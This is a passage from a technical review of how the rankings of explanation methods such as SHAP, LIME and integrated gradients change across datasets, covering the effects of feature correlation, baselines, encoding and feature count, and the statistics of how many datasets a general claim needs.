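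The results of Koriche and colleagues also show that the order can depend more on the metric than on the dataset. Their own method, MIP, searches for the best linear explanation that has at most five features and exactly reproduces the model's prediction for the case, which LIME's explanations do not have to do. In tests on new altered copies, LIME had a lower fidelity error than MIP on 14 of the 16 datasets. On relevance error, which is roughly how often the prediction changes among cases that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original, MIP did better on 15 datasets and tied on the other.

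### Older reversals in the OpenXAI benchmark

Earlier work also found reversals of this kind. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) reports separate results for seven real datasets and one synthetic one. To measure relative output stability, the researchers make tiny changes to a case and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. They take the largest ratio for each case, so lower scores are better. Because they report the results as logarithms, small differences can be important. The table gives scores for logistic regression models.

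| Dataset | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | SHAP or LIME? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.70 | 11.69 | 12.17 | SHAP |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | −0.42 | 12.01 | 12.82 | SHAP |
| Adult Income | 0.23 | 12.12 | 14.23 | SHAP |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.27 | 13.18 | 13.48 | SHAP |
| German Credit | −1.20 | 13.88 | 11.34 | LIME |
| Framingham Heart Study | −0.30 | 11.73 | 10.67 | LIME |
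| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.06 | 12.00 | 11.87 | LIME |

Integrated gradients clearly ranks first on every dataset in the table, while the order of SHAP and LIME varies. The gap on German Credit is 2.54, which is a factor of about 13 if these are natural logarithms. Even the smallest gap, on COMPAS, is about three standard errors. The standard errors reflect only the choice of test cases, though, because the researchers explained a single logistic regression for each dataset.

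SHAP and LIME both rank low on these datasets. Explanations made of random numbers scored between 12.3 and 15.5, and both methods scored much closer to that range than to integrated gradients. A small change to the metric can also change which of the two does better. If the change in the explanation is divided by the change in the case instead of the change in the output, LIME does better on the synthetic data and SHAP does better on COMPAS.

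The order also depends on the type of model, so an order that holds across datasets for one type may not hold for another. When Agarwal and colleagues explained neural networks, SHAP was more stable than LIME on Framingham (19.49 against 27.43) and less stable on Adult Income (14.49 against 12.95), the reverse of the logistic regression results on the same data. The plain gradient also ranked first on German Credit and Framingham, ahead of integrated gradients, which had ranked first for logistic regression, though by no more than about two standard errors.

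The faithfulness results varied less across datasets. For logistic regression, the benchmark compares each explanation with the model's own coefficients. Integrated gradients matched them perfectly on every dataset, LIME came close and SHAP did badly. On HELOC, for example, the rank correlation with the coefficients was 0.946 for LIME and 0.291 for SHAP. This order is stable because the coefficients are slopes, which SHAP is not designed to estimate.

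LIME also scored better than SHAP on seven of the eight datasets in a neural-network test that slightly changes the features with the largest contributions. The exception was German Credit, where SHAP scored 0.063 and LIME 0.056 (higher is better). That gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it may not be a real reversal.

### What an average over many datasets leaves out

Benchmarks of counterfactual methods can cover many datasets and still show little about whether the order of methods changes between them. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) compared their method, NICE, with six others on 40 datasets. NICE finds a similar case in the training data that the model puts in a different class, then copies that case's values into the original until the prediction changes. Separate versions optimize for few changes, small changes or realistic results.

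The loan applicant could get approved with a longer credit history, or with a higher income and lower debt. Both counterfactuals could come from copying values from the same neighbour. Which version of NICE ranks higher would then depend on whether the metric counts the changes or measures their size. Brughmans and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their data, where more realistic counterfactuals tended to need more or larger changes.

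They conclude that NICE outperforms the other methods on these criteria. Researchers often support such a conclusion by averaging each method's rank across datasets, but very different results can produce the same average. The numbers below are invented.

| Results of method A on 40 datasets | Average rank of A |
|---|---|
| First on 24, third on 16 | (24 × 1 + 16 × 3) ÷ 40 = 1.8 |
| First on 8, second on 32 | (8 × 1 + 32 × 2) ÷ 40 = 1.8 |

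If method B came second on all 40 datasets in the first row, its average rank would be 2.0. A would have the better average rank, but B would have beaten it on 16 datasets (40 per cent). A lender with data like those 16 would do better to choose B. Ranks also leave out the size of each win, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

NICE always finds a counterfactual, but five of the six methods compared with it do not guarantee one. Including only the cases where a method succeeded could make a method that fails on difficult cases look better than it is, and the share of difficult cases can vary between datasets.

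The choice of datasets also limits which reversals a benchmark can reveal. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) assembled about 50 tabular datasets to compare feature attribution methods. They left out ten regression datasets on which the models explained less than 30 per cent of the variation, so that the remaining models would perform similarly. This exclusion makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the benchmark can't show whether the order of methods changes when the model is poor. They also used a baseline of zero throughout and said that the effect of this choice needed more research. In the loan example, switching the baseline from the average to zero was enough to change which attribution ranked first.

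### Which orders held and which did not

The table counts datasets where the studies report them separately, and groups of models for Pereira and colleagues.

| Comparison | Metric | Result | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation against LIME and Kernel SHAP | Correlation with the effects of removal | Feature ablation first in 20 of 20 groups | Yes, but the metric resembles the method |
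| Kernel SHAP against LIME | Correlation with the effects of removal | Kernel SHAP ahead in 19 of 20 groups | Mostly |
| Kernel SHAP against LIME | Selectivity | LIME ahead in 14 groups, Kernel SHAP in 5, one tie | No, and the gaps are tiny |
| LIME against Kernel SHAP | Average change when the case changes | LIME ahead in 20 of 20 groups | Yes |
| LIME against feature ablation | Average change when the case changes | 10 groups each | No |
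| SHAP against LIME | Separation of features over repeated runs | SHAP ahead on 4 of 4 datasets | Yes |
| LIME against SHAP | Rank correlation after equal shifts | LIME ahead on 2 of 2 datasets | Yes, but the test favours slopes |
| InputXGradient against AGOP-IxG | Accuracy after removal and retraining | One dataset each | No |
| LIME against MAPLE | Fidelity error | LIME ahead on 10 datasets, MAPLE on 6 | No, but MAPLE could use more features |
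| MIP against LIME | Relevance error | MIP ahead on 15 of 16 datasets, one tie | Yes |
| Integrated gradients against SHAP and LIME | Relative output stability, logistic regression | Integrated gradients first on all 7 datasets listed | Yes |
| SHAP against LIME | Relative output stability, logistic regression | SHAP ahead on 4 datasets, LIME on 3 | No |

Some rows share datasets, so they are not independent evidence. Adult Income appears in three of these studies, and COMPAS, California Housing and Heart Disease data each appear in two. An order that holds in several studies may therefore have been tested on fewer kinds of data than a reader would expect from the number of studies.

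## Which properties of a dataset change the order?

At least five properties can change which explanation method scores best: the correlation between features, the position of the baseline value, the encoding of the columns, the number of features, and the shape of the function the model learns. The evidence is best for correlation and shape, because researchers can vary one property in synthetic data while holding the others fixed. Real datasets differ in all five at once, so when two of them rank the methods differently, researchers can rarely attribute the difference to a single property.

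### Correlated features

SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be filled in. The formula for this average, the Shapley value of feature i, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

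The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the missing features. Marginal removal draws their values from the whole dataset, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the known features. If a lender knows only that an applicant earns $56,000, marginal removal fills in debt payments from any applicant in the dataset, while conditional removal uses only those of applicants who earn about $56,000.

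Suppose a model has two features and uses only the first, so f(x) = x₁. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ.

| Known features | v with marginal removal | v with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | x₁ | x₁ |
| Feature 2 | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The two approaches can give different attributions for the same row. Under conditional removal, the best guess for x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂. The two possible feature orders each have a weight of one half, so the conditional contribution of feature 2 is ½(ρx₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = ρx₂/2. Feature 1 gets the rest, x₁ − ρx₂/2. Marginal removal gives x₁ to feature 1 and nothing to feature 2.

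The next table applies this to a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5. The last column is the result of a faithfulness test that replaces the top feature with its mean.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, any ρ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional, ρ = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Conditional, ρ = 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0 |

With the same model, the two methods tie in the test on the dataset with weak correlation, but the marginal method does far better on the other dataset. This case is not unusual, because the conditional method ranks the unused feature first in a fraction arcsin(ρ)/π of all cases, which is 3 per cent at ρ = 0.1 and 36 per cent at ρ = 0.9.

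Both answers are valid. The marginal values identify the feature the model reads, and the conditional values show which features carry information about the prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) discusses the same function and mainly uses the conditional approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two approaches give the same values only when the features are independent, so how much the choice matters depends on the dataset.

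In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the approaches on real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference.

They then ranked the features of loan applicants and set the top ones to their means, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. On data about leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The order of the methods reversed between the two datasets, but the tests also differed. The loan test measured how well a ranking identified the features the model uses, while the gene test measured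 how well it identified those that produced the outcome.

### Evidence from varying the correlation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used the same test on every dataset. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added the curves, and measured how well the sum predicted the model's output on new cases. They compared SHAP with partial dependence, an older method that sets a feature to each possible value and averages the model's predictions over the data. To get a curve from SHAP, they averaged the contributions of cases with similar values of the feature.

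The study covered 13 real datasets, nine synthetic designs and four types of model. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence where the features were independent, and better on real data with dependent features. The averaging step probably did not cause this difference, because the same averaging applied directly to the model's predictions did worse than every explanation method.

A model that multiplies two features, f(x) = x₁x₂, shows how correlation can produce this result. The partial dependence curves are flat because the other feature averages zero, so they explain none of the variation in the predictions. SHAP gives each feature (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the features. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, their product is nearly x₁², which a curve for one feature can represent. The SHAP curves explain 1 − (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²) of the variation, which is 3 per cent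 at ρ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at ρ = 0.9. However, the SHAP curve for x₁ is a poor guide to the effect of changing x₁ alone, because it includes the effect of x₂ changing along with x₁.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) used their XAI-Bench synthetic datasets to test the effect of correlation between features. They gave every pair of features the same correlation, raised it in steps to 0.99, and repeated each experiment ten times. On data with a linear rule and uncorrelated features, most methods scored above 0.9 for faithfulness. LIME's score fell by as much as 90 per cent at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE, like LIME, fits a linear model around each case, but its scores stayed fairly steady on two kinds of non-linear data.

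Part of the general decline probably comes from the metric, which removes a feature by replacing it with its expected value given the other features. In the two-feature model, removing feature 1 changes the prediction by x₁ − ρx₂, the part of x₁ that x₂ does not predict. The correlation between that part and x₁ is √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.14 at ρ = 0.99. Even a perfectly calculated marginal attribution would therefore lose most of its agreement with this metric as the correlation between the features rose.

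Liu and colleagues also built synthetic versions of two real datasets, on wine quality and forest fires, with the same correlations between features as the originals. They could calculate exact conditional Shapley values for the synthetic versions and compare each method's output with those values.

| Method | Correlation with exact values: wine | Correlation with exact values: forest fires |
|---|---|---|
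| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.804 |

When the model being explained is a decision tree, LIME beats MAPLE on the wine data but loses to it on the forest-fire data. The wine gap is larger than the variation between the ten repetitions, but the forest-fire gap of 0.025 is slightly smaller than LIME's standard deviation of 0.027, so the reversal is uncertain. SHAP beats both methods on both datasets. On the wine data, a method designed to estimate conditional values did better still, at 0.945, so the choice of reference gives an advantage to methods that use the same definition.

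### Baseline values and unrealistic cases

In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, analysts rated eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in missing features. The table shows how each version fills in the loan applicant's other features when only the income of 56,000 dollars is known.

| Version | Values that replace the missing features |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros |
| Mean baseline | The averages: 30 per cent debt payments, ten years of credit history, one missed payment |
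| Uniform | Random values between the lowest and highest in the data |
| Marginal | All the values of one randomly chosen applicant |
| Joint-marginal | Each value from a different randomly chosen applicant |
| Conditional | The values of applicants with similar incomes |
| Filtered conditional | The values of applicants who received a particular prediction |
| Counterfactual | The values of an altered case with a different prediction |

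If the features are independent, the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional rules are equivalent. If every column has a mean of zero, the zero and mean baselines are also equivalent. On a dataset with both properties, several of these methods would tie on any metric.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated an outcome that is the sum of four features, one of which has an average of 2. In a typical case, that feature contributes about 2 when the baseline is zero but nothing when the baseline is its average. Subtracting 2 from the whole column before training would remove the disagreement without changing the information in the data. Two teams could therefore start from the same records and reach different conclusions about whether the baseline matters because only one of them had centred its columns.

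Correlation also affects how realistic the test cases are. If ρ = 0.9 and x₁ = 2, x₂ lies between about 0.9 and 2.7 in 95 per cent of real cases. If a method replaces x₂ with a value from a randomly chosen case, the result falls outside that range 83 per cent of the time. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) includes a plot in which many of the altered cases lie well outside the training data. The model has had little or no training on such cases, so its output may be close to arbitrary. Matching that output still raises an explanation's score on a metric that uses the same kind of replacement.

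Some researchers avoid unrealistic cases by retraining the model after they remove features, but this works poorly when features duplicate each other. In Katakam's retraining test on Adult Income, replacing the top 5 to 10 per cent of columns raised accuracy slightly for four of the five methods, from 81.5 per cent to as much as 82.1. He suggests that the retrained model used correlated columns instead. When such substitutes exist, removing an important feature lowers accuracy only slightly, so the test can barely distinguish a good ranking from a poor one.

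### Encoding and scaling

Categories usually have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them. One-hot encoding creates a yes-or-no column for each category, and label encoding numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) points out that one-hot encoding can produce redundant explanations, such as separate contributions for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no".

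Splitting a yes/no feature into two columns can change which feature ranks first. Suppose smoking adds 2 points to a patient's risk score and age adds 1.5. With a single smoking column, smoking ranks first. With separate columns for yes and no, the model might add 1 point for a yes and subtract 1 for a no, which keeps the difference between smokers and non-smokers at 2. Measured from a non-smoker, each column contributes 1, so age ranks first. A test that removes one column at a time also creates records that mark a patient as both a smoker and a non-smoker.

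Encoding the same dataset differently can change the results of an evaluation. Adult Income has 13 features in the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues and 104 columns in Katakam's test, so a rule such as "remove the top 10 per cent" removes about one feature in the first version and about ten columns in the second.

Koenen and Wright tested encoding and scaling directly. They generated data with 12 features of equal importance, trained neural networks on it, and correlated each feature's contributions with its true effects across 1,000 cases. They repeated each setting 200 times. Methods with a baseline of zero did worse when the features were unscaled or only divided by their largest value, especially when the true effects were nonlinear. Label encoding caused a similar problem.

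Using the column averages as the baseline largely solved the problem for methods that allow a choice of baseline. When the researchers centred the numerical features and one-hot encoded the categorical ones, most methods gave similar results, except plain gradients and one variant of another method. The gap between two methods can therefore depend on a preparation step that many benchmarks mention only briefly. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so they can't show how large these effects are in data that has them.

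### The number of features

The maximum entropy of an explanation over d features is ln d. It is the same for every method on a given dataset, so it shifts the scores without changing the order of the methods. Dividing each score by this maximum makes datasets easier to compare but also leaves the order within each one unchanged.

The order can also change because small errors add up over many features. Suppose method A always divides the credit equally among four features and gives the rest zero. Method B gives 80 per cent of the credit to one feature and spreads the remaining 20 per cent over all the others as noise.

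| Number of features | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.72 | B |
| 1,776 | 1.39 | 2.00 | A |

Many LIME users limit the number of features in an explanation, which makes LIME behave like A. A method that estimates every feature's contribution from random samples is more like B. Entropy also does not measure whether the contributions are right. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations and found that complexity metrics scored the damaged ones better.

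More features also make the contributions harder to estimate. Exact Shapley values require the expected prediction for every possible set of known features. Four features give 16 such sets, but 1,776 features give more than 10⁵³⁴, so SHAP has to use a sample of them. LIME has a similar problem, because 1,000 altered copies of a case are too few to determine 1,776 separate coefficients without further restrictions. If a benchmark gives each method the same number of samples on every dataset, the method that works better with few samples may therefore rank higher on datasets with many features.

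### The shape of the learned function

LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near a case, so it should do best when that behaviour is roughly linear. If the model squares a feature, a line fitted to points spread evenly between −2 and 2 is flat, so LIME assigns the feature no importance, even at −2 and 2, where it adds 4 to the prediction.

Katakam's synthetic tests support this. He generated three datasets, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. In the linear dataset, the class depends on a weighted sum of five features. In the "sparse" dataset, it depends on curves and products of five features, and in the interaction dataset, mainly on products among six. The remaining features are noise. He trained the same type of neural network on each dataset and compared the explanations with the features' correct contributions, which he calculated from the rule that generated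 the classes.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| InputXGradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

These are average rank correlations, so higher is better. LIME comes second on the linear data and last on the other two datasets. Its lead over SHAP on the linear data is less than two standard errors by this metric but about three by the share of the top features that each method found (0.915 against 0.801). SHAP's lead on the other two datasets is far larger than the variation between Katakam's four repetitions.

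The general fall in scores from left to right is less meaningful than the change in order. In the linear data, 15 features have a correct contribution of zero, so they tie in the correct ranking. An explanation that ranks the other five perfectly but gives these 15 small, unequal contributions can reach a rank correlation of at most 0.76. In the sparse data, the score for each class uses only two or three features. If the correct contributions are based on the score of the predicted class, as they are in the linear data, this limit drops to between 0.52 and 0.62. SHAP's 0.511 would then be close to the limit.

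### The same rule inside two different models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand that each follow one known rule. In their conflict test, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In their interaction test, a category changes the weight of a numerical feature. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the average squared error of each method's contributions, so lower is better.

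| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

In the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling clearly beats integrated gradients on conflicts, while integrated gradients gets interactions exactly right. In the trained networks, the difference between the two methods is within the variation between repetitions on both tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that a conflict in their hand-built network switches off the unit that handles both features. The slope is then zero, so gradient methods give both features zero attribution. Training may spread the same rule over many units, so the slopes keep more of the information.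 A dataset can therefore affect the order of methods through the network that training happens to produce, and the effect can disappear in a different network that makes nearly the same predictions.

Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity from samples, so the gap between them on conflicts is more likely to come from estimation error than from a difference in what they explain.

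Software errors can also make results appear to depend on the dataset. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, had no error on the simplest hand-built network but an error of 62.9 on one that outputs class probabilities. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that a popular software library applies in the wrong place, and it fell to zero after they corrected this.

### A reversal that may be chance

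Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) used the XAI-Bench data in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*. A mesomorphic network produces a separate set of linear weights for each case, and these weights serve as its explanation. The researchers compared their version with LIME and SHAP explanations of a standard network. They repeated the comparison with ten random seeds, and the table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals.

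| Dataset | Faithfulness: random numbers | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP | Match with exact Shapley values: LIME | Match with exact Shapley values: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.00 |
| Non-linear | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.03 |
| Piecewise (a function with steps) | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |

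LIME scores higher than SHAP on faithfulness for the non-linear data and lower for the piecewise data, but the intervals overlap on both. SHAP's score minus LIME's changes by 0.11 between the two datasets, which is roughly two standard errors if the four scores are independent. That is too little to establish that the order reverses. Comparing the methods seed by seed would be a more precise test, because both explained the same networks.

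On the piecewise data, SHAP has the better faithfulness score, but LIME is clearly closer to the exact Shapley values. Liu and colleagues found SHAP closer than LIME on their non-linear data, with correlations of 0.810 and 0.711, whereas both methods score close to zero on the non-linear data here. The two studies use the same data generator but explain different networks, possibly with different settings. A finding that one method suits a certain kind of data may therefore not hold for a different model.

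### When the answer key describes the data instead of the model

Synthetic tests compare each explanation with one assumed to be correct, but Agarwal and colleagues object that this assumption may be wrong. Suppose features A and B determine the labels, and two other features, C and D, are closely correlated with them. A model can learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly identifies C and D would then get a lower score because it omits A and B.

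A model can lose little accuracy by using the wrong feature. If the outcome equals x₁ and the model uses ρx₂ instead, where ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂, the model still explains ρ² of the variation, which is 81 per cent at ρ = 0.9 and 98 per cent at ρ = 0.99. Which feature the model relies on more can then depend on the random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 features in four correlated groups. At a correlation of 0.9 within each group, two XGBoost models trained with different seeds ranked two features from the same group in opposite orders 48 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for features from different groups.

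Agarwal and colleagues direct the objection at XAI-Bench, but it only partly applies. Liu and colleagues calculate XAI-Bench's exact Shapley values from the trained model's predictions, not from the labels, so if a model relied on C and D, the answer key would reflect that.

Katakam's tests are more vulnerable to errors in the trained network. On the linear data, he calculates each feature's correct contribution by multiplying its slope in the true rule by its distance from its average. Because he standardised the features, InputXGradient applies the same formula to the trained network. If the network had learned the rule almost exactly, InputXGradient should have scored at least 0.76. It scored only 0.521, which may be due more to the network than to the method. Katakam limited the comparison to correctly classified cases to reduce this problem, but a model can reach the right class by using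 the wrong features.

Agarwal and colleagues generate data in which no feature can substitute for another. The cases form well-separated clusters, the features are independent within each cluster, and each cluster has its own list of features that determine the label. They argue that the most accurate model must use the listed features, because switching to them would improve any other model.

This design makes the data much less realistic, because income, debt and credit history are correlated in real loan data. It removes that correlation, which is the property that most clearly separates marginal from conditional methods. The argument also covers only the most accurate possible model and, as Lee and colleagues point out, gives no guarantee for the imperfect models that training produces.

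A feature can show which cluster a case belongs to, and therefore which list applies, without being on that list. SHAP may replace the feature's value with one from another cluster. If this changes the prediction, SHAP gives the feature credit, which is an error according to the answer key. A method that uses only small changes around the case would avoid this error.

Hand-built models such as those in XAI-Units follow the rule exactly, but the order of methods on them can disappear once a network learns the same rule from data. Liu and colleagues made imitation wine and forest-fire data that keep the correlations of the originals, but the features follow bell curves, which real columns often don't. They describe the choice as a trade-off between realistic data and a known correct answer.

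## How many datasets does a general claim need?

A claim that one explanation method generally beats another needs at least six datasets to pass even the simplest statistical test, and about 50 if the better method wins on only 70 per cent of them. Many comparisons use between two and five. Even a large number of datasets may only establish which method is better on average, not which will be better on the next dataset.

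Most research on how many datasets a general claim needs is about predictive models or other kinds of method, so applying its numbers to explanation methods is an inference. The same sampling formulas apply, but results may vary more across datasets for explanations than for predictions.

### Seven wins out of ten

Suppose method A scores better than method B on seven of ten datasets, and the ten are a random sample from a population, such as all lenders' loan data. The sign test gives the probability that two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven:

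p = 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 0.34

The numbers in brackets are how many of the 1,024 possible sequences give A seven, eight, nine and ten wins. The factor of 2 covers the cases where B is ahead instead. Two equally good methods would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The 95 per cent interval for A's share of wins in the population runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so B could be better on most datasets.

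| Datasets | Wins that A needs for p < 0.05 | Chance of getting them if A is better on 70% of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Impossible | 0% |
| 5 | Impossible | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 12% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 30 | 21 | 59% |
| 50 | 33 | 78% |

In Conti and colleagues' study of repeated runs, SHAP beat LIME in all four comparisons, which gives p = 0.125. In Koriche and colleagues' results, LIME beat MAPLE ten times and lost six times (p = 0.45), whereas MIP beat LIME 15 times without a loss (p = 0.00006). These p-values concern how far the results extend to other datasets, and a high one does not cast doubt on the results for the datasets tested.

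Testing on more datasets gives a more precise estimate of how often method A wins, but it doesn't make A win more often. If A won on 700 of 1,000 datasets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of wins would shrink to between 0.67 and 0.73. A lender that chose A on this evidence would still have about a 30 per cent chance of choosing the worse method for its own data.

### More cases do not replace more datasets

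Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses that the sample size in such a comparison is the number of datasets, however many cases each one contains. Extra cases measure the difference between two methods more precisely on one dataset, but they can't show how the difference would change on another. With N datasets of n cases each,

variance of the average difference = τ² ÷ N + σ² ÷ (N × n)

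where τ is the standard deviation of the true difference from dataset to dataset, and σ is the standard deviation from case to case. If τ is 0.1 and σ is 1, ten datasets with 100 cases each give a standard error of 0.045. Raising this to 10,000 cases each lowers the standard error only to 0.032. Forty datasets with 100 cases each give 0.022, with a twenty-fifth as many cases.

A pooled analysis estimates one effect for all the data, which amounts to assuming τ is zero. A varying-effects analysis lets the difference between A and B vary by dataset and estimates both its average and its spread. For example, A's lead over B on five datasets might be +0.30, +0.20, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.15, with 1,000 cases per dataset and a σ of 0.5.

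| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead, assuming it is the same on every dataset | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| A's average lead in the population, if it varies | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.31 |
| A's lead on the next dataset | 0.08 | −0.47 to 0.63 |

The first interval makes A look clearly better than B, although B did better on two of the five datasets. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' clarity results for the versions of SHAP depend on the same assumption, so a bank can't use their intervals to predict how a version would do on a sixth dataset.

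### Average ranks and the Friedman test

When researchers compare more than two methods, average ranks avoid two problems that Demšar describes: scores from different datasets may not be comparable, and one extreme score can dominate an average. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For k methods with average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is

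χ² = [12N ÷ (k(k + 1))] × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4]

If LIME, SHAP and feature ablation had average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on ten datasets, the Friedman statistic would be 10 × (12.5 − 12) = 5, with a p-value of 0.08. The same average ranks on 20 datasets would give a statistic of 10 and a p-value of 0.007. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) also gives a less conservative version of the test, which lowers the first p-value only to 0.075.

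A significant result shows that some of the methods differ, but not which. A common follow-up, the Nemenyi test, requires two average ranks to differ by at least

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ 6N)

where q depends on the number of methods and is 3.03 for eight. Eight methods on five datasets, as in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison, would have to differ by 4.7 ranks. The largest gap among their three ranked metrics was 4.6, between the best and worst versions of SHAP on contrastivity. The formula ignores that they also averaged over several models, and *MARS* (2026) notes that the test often misses differences when there are few datasets. But it does show how little five datasets can establish about eight methods.

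Whether two methods differ significantly can also depend on which other methods are compared with them. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, construct an example in which methods A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets, by the same margin. A test on these two alone finds no difference. If three more methods are added, B's average rank is 1.5 places better than A's and the difference becomes significant, because the added methods rank between A and B only on the datasets where B wins.

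Researchers who include several weaker variants of their own method can create this effect by accident. When the new method beats an established one, its variants may beat it too, pushing the established method several places down the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods directly, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test is usually more sensitive because it also uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes that those differences are distributed symmetrically.

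### How agreement grows with the number of datasets

*STRABLE* (2026) benchmarks 445 ways to make predictions from tables that contain text. It treats its 108 datasets as a random sample and estimates how close its ranking of these methods is to the one the whole population of datasets would give.

The researchers first drew pairs of non-overlapping sets of datasets and compared the rankings from each pair using Kendall's correlation. Rankings from two sets of 54 datasets had an average correlation of 0.86, meaning that about 7 per cent of method pairs changed order. The sets could not be larger than 54, so the researchers fitted a theoretical curve and extended it to two sets of 108, which gave a correlation of about 0.90. Finally, they allowed for sampling error in both rankings of each pair. The population's ranking has no sampling error, so a single sample's ranking should be closer to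 it than to another sample's.

| Datasets | Estimated correlation with the population's ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.863 | 6.9% |
| 54 | 0.903 | 4.9% |
| 108 | 0.931 | 3.5% |

Using four times as many datasets halves the number of errors. Most of the remaining errors are likely to be between methods that perform almost equally well, so they matter little.

The theory also gives the probability that an average over N datasets puts two methods in the right order:

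probability = Φ(√N × Δ ÷ ν)

If method A is better than method B on 70 per cent of datasets and the gaps between them follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 0.52 times the standard deviation of the gap from dataset to dataset. The average result then favours A 82 per cent of the time with three datasets, 95 per cent with ten and 99.8 per cent with 30. Identifying the method that is better on average therefore takes far fewer datasets than proving that it is better with a sign test.

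In this model, ν is larger when two methods suit different kinds of data. A large average gap can therefore be harder to confirm than a small one that is nearly the same on every dataset.

A reliable average can also hide large differences between groups of datasets. The ranking on the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell had a correlation of only 0.09 with the ranking on the third with the most, and about 45 per cent of pairs were in opposite orders. Someone with a table full of long text would therefore learn little from the average ranking, even though it is based on 108 datasets.

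### Estimating the number from a pilot study

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, published a method in October that estimates how many datasets a particular study needs. They define external validity as the probability that two independent versions of a study, each with n datasets, would give similar results. The calculation has six steps:

1. Rank the methods on each dataset in a pilot study.
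2. Choose a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two rankings are. One kernel compares the position of a single method, another the top of the ranking and a third the whole order.
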